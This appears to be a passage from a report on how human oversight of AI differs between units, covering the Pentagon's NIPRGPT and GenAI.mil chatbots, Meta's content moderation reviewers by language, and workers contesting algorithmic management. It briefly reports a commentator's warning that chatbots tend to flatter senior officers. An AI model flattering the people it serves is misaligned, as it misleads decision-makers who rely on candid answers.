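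The Army also had its own tools to promote. It already ran a chatbot called CamoGPT, and its Enterprise LLM Workspace went online in May 2025, a month after the decision to block NIPRGPT. Garciga objected to the Air Force's whole approach as well as its security, arguing that the government had no need to spend money reinventing what companies already sold. But the Army also blocked at least one other early government chatbot and pressed its software suppliers to change their contracts to protect Army data. The Pentagon's AI office later endorsed the Workspace for joint headquarters worldwide.

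Both motives probably played a part. A security test of NIPRGPT and the Workspace against the same standard could help distinguish the two motives, but the Army does not appear to have published one.

The block shows that the Army had the authority to contest another service's system and used it, but it is weaker evidence that the Army could evaluate the system better. Neither service's public case includes how often NIPRGPT gave wrong answers on that service's own work, although a cybersecurity FAQ might leave such results out. The Army could also refuse NIPRGPT more easily because it had alternatives. The Marine Corps had pointed its people to NIPRGPT, and its AI lead, Captain Christopher Clark, said in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform* that Marines had no service-wide tool until the Pentagon supplied one. A similar block there would have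 been harder on users.

Neither service's account mentions a data leak from NIPRGPT, so the dispute is evidence of a difference between units and not of harm.

### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, launched GenAI.mil, a single site for commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. The department announced that AI had "reached all desktops" in the Pentagon and at US bases around the world (War Department, 2025). More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors were due to get access. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", and no unit had to show first that it could check the output.

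NIPRGPT's users had three weeks to move off the platform. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, the Air Force provided no tool for exporting their files and chats, and it acknowledged in a memo that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need".

By early February 2026, five of the six military branches had adopted GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton. The other branches adopted GenAI.mil on different terms. The Navy called it its "mandated platform", which seems to tell people which chatbot to use rather than require everyone to use one. The Army kept access to its earlier AI models.

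The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that GenAI.mil had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026. The 1.5 million is much more likely to include people who tried it once or twice than to count only daily users. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, writes only that 1.5 million workers "now use" the platform. In February, a Pentagon official had counted 1.1 million "unique users", which normally means everyone who has logged in at least once. By the start of July the total was almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. If 1.5 million people really used the platform every day in June, that would be almost nine in ten of all its users a few weeks later.

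The number of people with access is larger than either of the other two figures. In February, when the department counted 1.1 million users, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel".

ChatGPT did not arrive until August 31, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). xAI's Grok arrived the same day. The department had required each chatbot to be cleared at Impact Level 5 but had set no conditions for the units that would use it.

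Anthropic's Claude was also due to join the portal. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless" in August 2026, but litigation continued in October. Anthropic's restrictions would have applied to every unit, including those with few people to enforce rules of their own.

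### What the rules ask of users and commands

The Marine Corps has published unusually detailed rules. Its guidance for all commands (Marine Corps, 2024) covered every kind of generative AI. Its *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) then made GenAI.mil the standard platform. The table compares both documents with the Air Force's rules for NIPRGPT.

| | Marine Corps, all generative AI (December 2024) | Air Force, NIPRGPT (July 2025) | Marine Corps, GenAI.mil (January 2026) |
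|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Depends on the tool's approval | Barred | Barred |
| Who checks the output | The user, who should "distrust and verify" it | The user | The user |
| Label on AI-written documents | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but the 2024 guidance still applies |
| Testing | Developers and system owners, repeatedly | Security tests by a red team | Not mentioned |
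| Can a command refuse? | Bans "discouraged" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but other approved tools remain available |

All three sets of rules make the individual user responsible for catching errors, but units don't all have the same means to do so. A reservist quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* used Gemini to help draft 60-day training plans and noticed that the drafts lacked the military's doctrinal terms. Someone who had never written such a plan might not have noticed. The reservist also warned that some colleagues had little or no experience with generative AI.

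The 2024 guidance also required each command to set up a team of specialists to assess AI tools and make sure that developers and users followed recognized methods of risk assessment. But small commands have the same obligation as large ones, and the guidance doesn't make access conditional on meeting it. For GenAI.mil, the repeated testing would fall to the Pentagon office that runs the platform. A Marine unit that found a recurring fault could write to the Pentagon's help desk and then to named Marine Corps officers, but it could not correct the model itself.

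The Marine Corps discourages commands from banning generative AI but does not prohibit bans. A command that wants to buy or build a separate tool needs approval from the Marine Corps' deputy commandant for information. Commands can also add their own rules, as Marine Corps University has done for its students, faculty and staff. Individuals could also choose not to use the chatbot, at least at first. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop, "I don't feel forced to use it", and planned to wait for specific instructions.

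The rules on data have since loosened. A Marine Corps guide, Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, lists 36 categories of personal information that users could enter by late November 2026, including Social Security numbers. The Army had worried about this kind of information, and the Air Force had barred it from NIPRGPT. GenAI.mil may protect it better, but the new rules require finer judgment. For example, they allow "medical information" but not "protected health information", which includes medical records. An administrative clerk would have to tell the two apart, and a mistake could lead to disciplinary action.

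Training has been uneven over time and perhaps between services. The department announced free sessions at launch, but more than a week later service members told DefenseScoop that they had received no formal training or comprehensive guide. In January the Marine Corps directed users to self-help materials. Its guide now refers to a mandatory basic AI course, but describes the platform as open to all Marines for immediate use. Requiring Marines to pass the course before their accounts were activated would screen individual users, but it wouldn't test whether their units could monitor the tool.

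### The case for a common platform

The department's strongest argument for a secure platform is that it keeps sensitive data out of the public chatbots troops were already using. Some of the people DefenseScoop interviewed had used commercial models for emails, awards and performance reviews. A common platform also gave the Marine Corps a service-wide tool, which it had lacked, and ended some duplicate spending. Officials hope to avoid dependence on one supplier by offering several companies' models.

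The platform could save a lot of staff time. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described a report to Congress that would take five staff hours with AI instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, the total would be 273,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about 130 people. This estimate is generous because it applies one example, from an official promoting the platform, to every report.

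It is also unclear how much of the five hours goes to checking. But even if staff spent another 45 hours comparing each draft with its sources, they would still save 150 hours per report.

A common platform could also make oversight more equal. One central team could test the models on typical work from each service and send the results to units that couldn't run such tests themselves. The months of security testing before ChatGPT's release show that the department can do one kind of shared oversight. But The Next Web points out that the department has not published error rates or any other assessment of the quality of GenAI.mil's answers. This leaves smaller units in particular without a safeguard, because they depend most on tests run by others.

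### The case against it

Some of the objections inside the department were about the product itself. One defense official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT. The official also worried that Gemini drew on stored web pages unless the user turned that setting off. Earlier military chatbots drew on documents that users had chosen for their own work, so a maintenance unit, for example, could limit answers to its own manuals.

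GenAI.mil also lets users upload documents, which weakens this objection. The default setting still matters because inexperienced users are unlikely to know it exists. The official called the web data "catastrophic for accuracy", while the department claimed at launch that using it "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" (made-up answers). Neither offered test results.

A small test could resolve the disagreement. Testers could put the same 200 questions from one service's work to Gemini with the web setting on and off, then have specialists mark the answers. If 10 of the 200 answers under one setting were wrong, the true error rate on such questions would probably be between about 2% and 9%. That is precise enough to reveal a catastrophic loss of accuracy, but not a small one. Repeating the test for each service would show whether the best setting for the Air Force was also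 best for the Marine Corps.

Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, worries more about users. Burke argues in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that language models look easy to use but take subject knowledge and practice to use well, and that most users have no formal training. Burke also warns that chatbots tend to flatter, which could be especially harmful to senior officers whose subordinates already hesitate to disagree with them. If so, a high-ranking headquarters with plenty of analysts could still have weak oversight. This is informed opinion rather than evidence from GenAI.mil, but it is a good reason not to measure oversight capacity by counting staff.

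The Next Web considers most current uses fairly low-risk, since a human reviewer can catch a wrong statistic in a draft report. That is reasonable for a report that several offices will read. The people DefenseScoop interviewed raised harder cases, such as a safety worksheet for a rifle range or a weather analysis for a drone flight, where a small unit might act on a mistake the same day. An infantry corporal had already used the platform to help write a company's standard procedures. The corporal stressed the need to check facts and received praise for the work, but an overlooked error in such procedures could affect everyone who followed them.

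The department disclosed in April that staff had also created more than 100,000 semi-autonomous AI agents in under five weeks, for jobs such as drafting after-action reports and reviewing images. Users who read every chatbot answer may not check everything an agent does.

### What auditors have found

No public audit appears to have examined GenAI.mil itself, and no public report seems to link it to a specific injury or failed operation. The closest independent review is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026 by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. It describes how a central AI office writes guidance and the services and agencies carry it out with staff and money they find themselves. Under a 2023 strategy, they are to do this according to "self-assessed maturity levels", which lets a less developed service move more slowly but also lets it grade itself. GenAI.mil's launch did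 not depend on these grades.

GAO asked 10 parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment, while three didn't know whether there would be any. Six of the 10 had identified operational risks. Some safeguards were missing, but the answers can't be used to rank the services, because each described a different use and some uses may be much riskier than others. The survey also took place between June and August 2025, before GenAI.mil existed, and GAO warned that 10 cases can't represent the whole department.

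Some obstacles differed from one service to another, and better training would not remove them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that the department's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms.

The services had also lost their main forum for sharing information. The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and the Army blocked NIPRGPT during that gap. Air Force officials told GAO that they had trouble obtaining other services' practices in this period, while they were building their own governance. Regular meetings would have given the Army and the Air Force a place to compare their security evidence on NIPRGPT, though they might not have settled the dispute.

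The central office has little capacity to help individual units. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized responsible AI posts by February 2026, when the Pentagon counted 1.1 million GenAI.mil users. Officials doubted they would fill the rest during a reorganization. These employees are not responsible for checking chatbot answers, but central testing is more important when units share a platform, and testing requires staff. The department has agreed to address the staffing problem and to give the council a charter. It also agreed to a GAO recommendation, from a separate review of AI purchases, to require officials to collect lessons learned.

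### Maven

Maven is a military AI system that finds and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. The Marine Corps now lists the Maven Smart System among its six standard platforms, alongside GenAI.mil. An error in targeting can do far more damage than one in a memo, so differences in review between commands could matter a great deal. There appears to be no public information on how many people review Maven's output in each command or what training they have.

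## Automated content moderation at Meta across languages and countries

Meta has to publish how many people review content on Facebook and Instagram in Europe, whereas the Pentagon has no such obligation for Maven. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to report every six months on the error rates of their automated moderation and the languages of their moderators.

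The units here are the teams that review content in each language. They apply the same global rules with help from Meta's AI, but in the first half of 2025 the company listed 635 reviewers for German, three for Latvian and none for Irish. Facebook can do harm by mistakenly deleting a legitimate post or leaving a threat online.

### How the classifier, the reviewers and the appeals fit together

A classifier is software that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Depending on the estimate, Facebook leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) says that reviewers label each violation with the rule it broke, and that Meta uses these labels to train the classifier.

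Reviewers also help test new classifiers. Before launching one, Meta runs it silently, much as hospitals do with the sepsis model, and reviewers check what it would have done with current posts. After launch, Meta monitors how often users appeal and how often they win. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may send a sample of decisions to human labelers or withdraw the classifier.

A shortage of reviewers in one language can weaken classifier training, appeals and error monitoring at once. Suppose a new ethnic insult spreads in Latvian. With few reviewers, Meta gets few labeled examples, so the classifier is slow to learn the word. If the classifier then starts deleting news reports that quote the insult, the journalists' appeals need a reviewer who understands Latvian. If the reviewer misreads the posts and rejects the appeals, the appeal success rate stays low, so the engineers see nothing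 abnormal. The mistaken decisions may also become training data for the classifier.

Translation only partly solves this problem. In an experiment with Mandarin posts, *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* found that English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of translated posts differently from native speakers.

Facebook relies more on human reviewers when enforcing a rule depends more on understanding language. It removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. Automation accounted for 94% of removals for nudity, but 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Reviewers rarely need to know a particular language to judge nudity, so Meta can send it to a global pool of about 4,600 reviewers. They usually do need to know the language to judge threats and insults, so a small language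 team can't hand those cases to the pool.

### Reviewers and reversals by language

The table combines figures from Meta's report for selected languages. The last column is the share of automated removals on Facebook that Meta later reversed.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in main countries | Users per reviewer | Removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak | 69 | 3.3 million | 48,000 | 9.8% |
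| German | 635 | 37.1 million | 58,000 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 106,000 | 23.1% |
| Romanian | 84 | 12.6 million | 150,000 | 6.0% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 181,000 | 9.7% |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 191,000 | 16.2% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 367,000 | 10.2% |
| Maltese | 1 | Under 1 million | Unknown | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | 6.3% |

Germany had 32.9 million users and Austria 4.2 million, or about 58,000 for each German-language reviewer. Latvia had 1.1 million users and three reviewers, or about 367,000 users per reviewer, more than six times the German-language figure. Matching the German-language ratio would take 19 Latvian reviewers. Three people working 40 hours a week cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours, so they can't keep even one person on duty around the clock. On the same schedule, the German-language team could have about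 150 people working at any time.

However, a small language can have more reviewers per user than a larger one. Slovak had more per user than German and far more than Polish, which had more than seven times as many users as Slovak.

These ratios are rough. The reviewers also handle Instagram, but the user counts cover only Facebook. Many people in Latvia post in Russian, and Meta has additional reviewers for languages that are not official in the EU. The table omits Spanish and Portuguese, which had 3,045 and 2,154 reviewers, because Meta's teams for those languages also provide global coverage.

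Meta may count some moderators under several languages. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found that Meta's reports for the second half of 2025 listed all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in English. The reported number of moderators for a language may therefore overstate the time spent moderating content in it.

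The number of users is also a poor substitute for the number of posts that need review. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* adjusted for the volume of content, but only on YouTube and X. On average, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had 55% as many moderators per unit of content as English on YouTube, and 7.5% as many on X. Meta covered nearly all of the EU's official languages, more than X did, but the study has no comparable ratio for Meta's platforms.

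### Why a low reversal rate can be a bad sign

A shortage of reviewers does not always go with a higher reversal rate. Latvian has fewer reviewers than German but a lower rate. Maltese, with one reviewer, has the highest rate in the table, but Italian, with 343, has the second highest.

A low reversal rate can mean that the classifier rarely makes mistakes or that people rarely correct them. Suppose the classifier removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages. In the first, 200 removals are wrong and Meta reverses 160 of them, a rate of 16%. In the second, 300 are wrong but Meta reverses only 60, a rate of 6%. The second language has a lower rate but 240 uncorrected mistakes, compared with 40 in the first. Meta acknowledges that not all errors lead to reversals and not all reversals are errors, and it calls the rate only a "directionally approximate indicator of accuracy".

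Reversal rates also depend on the kinds of posts removed in each language. Facebook restored about 55 items for every 100 complaints about nudity removals, but only 12 for every 100 complaints about hateful conduct removals. A language with many nudity removals could have a high reversal rate for reasons unrelated to its reviewers. These ratios are approximate because some restored items came from earlier complaints.

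The company-wide average is even less useful for finding weak units. Meta reports a combined reversal rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram, which is lower than Facebook's rate for any of the EU's 24 official languages. The combined figure probably includes accounts and other items that the language figures leave out, so it can't be a benchmark for Latvian or Italian.

Reversed removals also provide no information about harmful posts that the classifier missed. According to Trujillo and colleagues' audit, Facebook's automation had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. If 1,000 of a million posts broke the rules, it would flag about 542 posts, 22 of them by mistake, and leave 480 violations for reviewers and users to find. Its accuracy would still round to 100%, because almost all of the million posts are harmless.

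The EU figures are good evidence that oversight capacity differs between languages, but they don't show that more people suffer harm in languages with few reviewers.

### Myanmar in 2018

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook commissioned an assessment of its role from Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit consultancy, and published it in November 2018. The consultancy concluded that people had used the platform to incite violence and cause harm offline. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent this.

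Reuters reported in 2018 that only two Burmese speakers were reviewing problem posts for Facebook in early 2015. By November 2018, Facebook had 99 Burmese-language reviewers. It said it had found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it, up from 13% a year earlier. The increase is consistent with more reviewers helping to train a better classifier, but Facebook was improving its technology at the same time.

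The violence, the hateful posts and the shortage of Burmese reviewers are well documented. That more reviewers would have prevented some of the violence is a plausible inference, since Facebook was many people's main source of news. But the army planned and carried out the attacks, and nobody can establish how many people would have escaped if Facebook had removed the posts faster. Nicholas and Bhatia go somewhat further in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, writing that harmful content left online has fueled violence and even genocide.

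Burmese was also unusually hard for software to process. Most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a nonstandard way of encoding Burmese letters, so the same word could reach Facebook as two different strings of characters. Hiring more reviewers to read the posts would not have solved this encoding problem on its own.

### The 2021 documents

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. The New York Times reported that, according to one of them, Facebook allocated 87% of the time it budgeted for classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world. North America had about 10% of daily users. If the American share is assumed to cover all of North America, Facebook budgeted roughly 60 times as much time per user there as elsewhere.

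Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete because they excluded its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. This is a fair objection to using the 87% as a measure of all moderation, but fact-checkers judge whether claims are true, so they could not have replaced reviewers who recognize threats or hate speech.

According to Reuters, the documents also showed that in 2020 Facebook had no AI classifier for misinformation in Burmese or for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages, although it considered both Myanmar and Ethiopia at high risk. Facebook said in 2021 that it had since introduced hate speech detection in the two Ethiopian languages and that its reviewers covered more than 70 languages. The documents are evidence that safeguards were missing, but they don't establish how much violence resulted.

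### From human reviewers to AI

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, simplify its content policies and concentrate automated enforcement on serious violations. For less serious ones, it would wait for a user to report a post. That approach should reduce wrongful removals, but it depends more on users who know how to report a post and on reviewers who can understand it. Meta was slower to settle its approach elsewhere, and wrote in a report on its European practices, updated in June 2026, that it was still evaluating how the changes applied to its products.

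Enforcement in Europe seems to have fallen anyway. An analysis by the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar, cited in the Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 and attributed this to the new policies. A German analysis, *Recht ohne Reichweite*, found that Facebook and Instagram removed a clearly smaller share of the illegal content that users reported. Meta may have removed fewer posts by mistake, but the German result suggests that it also left more illegal posts online.

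Meta then began to replace reviewers with large language models. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* described this as a transition over several years that would let people concentrate on the most sensitive and difficult decisions. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI was doing 50% of content review by June 2026. The company planned for AI to do more than 90% of the review of some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Social Media Today found that Meta's August 2026 report showed a 23% fall in its moderation staff for the EU, from about 7,700 to 5,900.

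Such cuts may be especially risky for small teams. The German team could lose 150 reviewers and still have nearly 500, but a single resignation would cut the Latvian team's capacity by a third. The new AI also still depends on people. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta trained its own model on human moderators' decisions. As the number of moderators falls, Meta will have fewer new decisions for teaching the model about changes in slang or politics.

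In November 2026, Meta employees told The Guardian about "skeleton teams" and AI that misunderstands nuance, particularly outside English, and deletes legitimate posts, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It also said that users could appeal.

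Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide worse results in small languages. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and the AI makes 15% fewer than people in languages that account for 95% of decisions, but 25% more in the rest. Total mistakes would still fall by 13%. Meta has not published a breakdown by language that would show whether this is happening, and the employees' accounts don't show how common the errors are.

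Other recent figures are also hard to interpret. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a monitoring group, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Some of this increase may reflect better reporting, and some of the takedowns may have been justified. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram, but reports that false positives rose by over 100%. People produce hundreds of billions of items on the two platforms each quarter, and even a rate of 0.05% would mean 100 million wrongful removals per 200 billion items.

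### Who can contest a decision

Users in the EU have more ways to challenge Meta than most users elsewhere. The DSA bars platforms from deciding internal appeals by automated means alone, and it lets users take disputes to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In the first half of 2025, these bodies sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook and reversed the company in 295 (60%). But Meta reports implementing the decisions in only 32% of disputes. People who appeal to an outside body probably have stronger cases than most, so the 60% isn't an estimate of Facebook's overall error rate.

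Weatherbed reports in *Instagram and Facebook are breaking the EU's illegal content rules* that the European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta breaches the DSA's rules on illegal content, moderation and transparency. Users in Myanmar and Ethiopia don't have even the imperfect rights that the DSA gives users in the EU.

Users anywhere can ask the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds, to review a decision, but it accepts few cases. Two of its 2021 decisions show how language affects appeals. In one, Facebook had removed a Punjabi post critical of India's ruling party and told the user it lacked the capacity to review an appeal during the pandemic. It restored the post only after the Board selected the case. In the other, Facebook had treated a Burmese post about the military coup as an attack on Chinese people. The Board concluded that the insult targeted the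 Chinese state, and recommended that Meta provide its internal rules in the languages in which its moderators review content.

The Board can also criticize policies that affect every language. In April 2025 it called the January changes hasty and asked Meta to assess their effects on human rights. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations, though not necessarily agreed with them, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Board had also agreed to advise on expanding Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, outside the United States. Its advice can improve the rules for all users, but the Board can't add reviewers for languages such as Latvian, which has three.

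### Is it the same AI in every language?

Meta's classifier may itself be worse in some languages, although this account has so far treated the AI as one system with uneven oversight. Users of those languages could then face more mistakes even if every language had the same number of reviewers relative to its needs.

Meta's own description partly supports this explanation. Some of its automation works in any language, while it develops other tools for specific languages. In 2020, Facebook ran a hate speech classifier on posts in English but not on posts in Amharic.

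Research on other languages supports this. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, for which developers have little training data. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that more data would not be enough, because developers design language models around English. Such models can perform poorly on languages that build long words from many parts, or on posts that mix two languages. If so, hiring more reviewers would improve appeals but would not fully correct the classifier.

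However, the two explanations are hard to separate because reviewers produce the labels that train the classifier. A classifier can be poor because there were too few reviewers for years. Companies may also neglect both. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, which focuses on Africa, describes a shortage of human moderators and of investment in AI in parts of the world that platforms consider unprofitable.

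The European figures don't show which explanation is correct either. Italian and Romanian are related languages, yet their reversal rates were 23.1% and 6.0%. Linguistic structure is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but differences in the posts, users' willingness to appeal or reviewers' decisions could.

Meta could measure classifier mistakes and oversight separately by having independent fluent speakers judge 400 automated removals in each language. The share they considered wrong would measure the classifier's mistakes, and the share of those mistakes that Meta had already reversed would measure its oversight. If 20% of the removals were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. At two minutes per post, reviewing the samples for all 24 official EU languages would take 320 hours, or eight 40-hour weeks. To compare missed violations, Meta would also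 need a sample of posts that users had reported but it had left online. For Irish, Meta would have to hire outside speakers because it lists no reviewers.

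## Workers' power to challenge the same management software in different countries

Workers who challenge their employer's software may be risking their jobs, whereas a Facebook user who appeals a deletion risks little. Many large employers use software to do part of a manager's work, a practice known as algorithmic management. The software assigns tasks, sets schedules, scores performance and sometimes dismisses people. In a call center, it might transcribe every call, check whether the agent followed the script and turn the results into a score that affects pay.

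A multinational firm can use similar management software in many countries, but what workers can do about its mistakes depends heavily on local law. Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) gathered cases from around the world in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, written for the International Labour Organization, the United Nations' labor agency. They warn that such software can invade privacy, reproduce bias and intensify work.

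### What a worker needs

Workers' ability to contest software's scores is part of oversight capacity because workers often notice errors that their managers can't see. A delivery driver, for instance, knows that a detour the software marked as "unexplained" was due to a closed road. To get the resulting score changed, the driver must know that software produced it, see the data behind it and reach someone with the authority to reverse it. The driver also needs protection from retaliation, or keeping quiet will be the safest choice.

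In 2018, the union representing hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas won the right to bargain over new technology at 34 casino resorts. When one employer introduced a phone app that set the order in which housekeepers cleaned rooms, the union asked for the app's data. A member's son wrote a program that found hundreds of cases in which a housekeeper had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. Housekeepers also mapped the zigzag routes the app assigned, and the union showed the maps to the app's developers at the bargaining table. The employer agreed to give workers back some control over their routes.

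Retaliation is harder to prevent when software records everything. Sean O'Brady, who studies call centers, told Isaacs (*Angry callers, complex calls*, 2026) that managers can now search AI transcripts for every mistake by an employee they want to dismiss, perhaps one who complained about working conditions. Suppose an agent takes 11,000 calls a year and makes a small mistake in 1% of them. A supervisor who listens to ten calls a month would expect to hear roughly one mistake a year, while software that checks every call could find 110. O'Brady said arbitrators often don't recognize such evidence as targeted, because a manager could produce it for anyone.

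### What a German works council can do

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them in dealings with management. Germany's Works Constitution Act requires management to get the council's agreement on technology that monitors workers' performance or behavior. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute can go to an arbitration board, as one did at Amazon's Alexa business. The resulting 2020 agreement bars the company from using algorithm-generated performance data to promote or dismiss workers.

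At Deutsche Telekom, a large German telecommunications company, management must consult the works council before buying new technology. A joint committee of managers and employee representatives then assesses the risk to workers and decides whether formal negotiations are necessary. In particular, the committee considers whether the software can track individuals, because the company's agreements allow managers to see performance data only for groups of at least five. Employees can see their own results, but team leaders may not ask for them. The agreements also ban using speech analysis to monitor employees' emotions.

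A works council can have the authority to block a tool without the expertise to evaluate it. A policy brief by INCODING, a research project on algorithmic management, examined an industrial company and a delivery service in Germany and found that neither works council could analyze and shape the technology. The delivery service's council claimed that managers were informally using the app's data to discipline workers, which management strongly denied. The council would have had trouble proving its claim without being able to analyze the system.

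In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski (2024) studied a German logistics company whose works council prevented management from using new software to cut jobs or raise performance targets. Doellgast and colleagues report that the study found no worker involvement once the system was running, partly because management knew far more about it than workers did. The German public agencies in the opening section similarly had strong powers before launch but did little monitoring afterward. German law lets works councils bring in an outside AI expert, which could help if the council knows what to ask.

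### Contact centers in Germany, Norway and the United States

Contact centers have long been among the first workplaces to adopt new technology for managing people (Doellgast, O'Brady and colleagues, 2023, *AI in contact centers*), which makes them a good place to study these differences. In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2022) compared contact centers at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Worker representatives in both countries won limits on monitoring, but in different ways.

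The German works council negotiated rules in advance. In Norway, management introduced software that increased surveillance and recorded workers' computer screens. When the union couldn't reach a compromise with management, it complained to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, which ruled the monitoring illegal. The two sides then resumed negotiations and later limited how an AI speech tool could be used to identify individuals' performance.

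In *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (Greco, 2023), Doellgast says that going to the regulator seemed less efficient than negotiating, but that Norway's data protection laws cover every worker. Many German workers have a weak works council or no collective agreement, so an employee of a German firm could have less practical power to contest software than an employee of a Norwegian firm, even though German works councils have stronger formal rights. The study compares two companies rather than two units of one company. It is evidence that safeguards differ, but not that workers in either country are harmed more.

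Doellgast considers workers' rights in the United States much weaker than in either country. American unions can negotiate limits, and some contracts restrict the use of call times to discipline agents. But in a 2025 survey of 1,634 union members, 62.1% said their contract had no provision on automated management or surveillance, or that they didn't know of one, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). The share who reported at least one provision ranged from 17.4% in AFSCME, a large public-sector union, to 54.5% in SEIU, a service workers' union. Some who answered "don't know" may have had protections, but they would struggle to use them without knowing about them.

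### IBM in Germany and Japan

In August 2019, IBM Japan introduced AI software that evaluated employees on 40 items, and it used the results in salary reviews. When a union asked which factors the software considered, the company refused to say. The union took the dispute to Tokyo's labor relations commission in 2020, and the two sides settled in 2024. IBM Japan agreed to disclose how it uses AI in salary reviews and to negotiate if the union has questions about the method.

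A 2020 agreement between IBM Germany and its works councils prohibits fully automated decisions with immediate effects on employees. It requires extra oversight or negotiation for uses such as career planning, and permits low-risk uses such as training recommendations that only the employee and a direct supervisor can see. An ethics council, which includes AI experts and representatives of both sides, hears employees' complaints and can correct the AI's recommendations.

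German employees had somewhere to take a complaint in 2020, while their Japanese colleagues waited until 2024 for an explanation of software that had been affecting their pay for about five years. A company can therefore accept oversight in one country while resisting a request for basic information in another. The two units may not have used the same software, however, and the dispute doesn't establish that anyone in Japan was paid incorrectly.

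### Uber drivers in a Dutch court

Workers with no works council or union contract may have to go to court. Uber drivers did so in the Netherlands, where the company has its international headquarters, under the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Among other things, the GDPR limits when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect a person.

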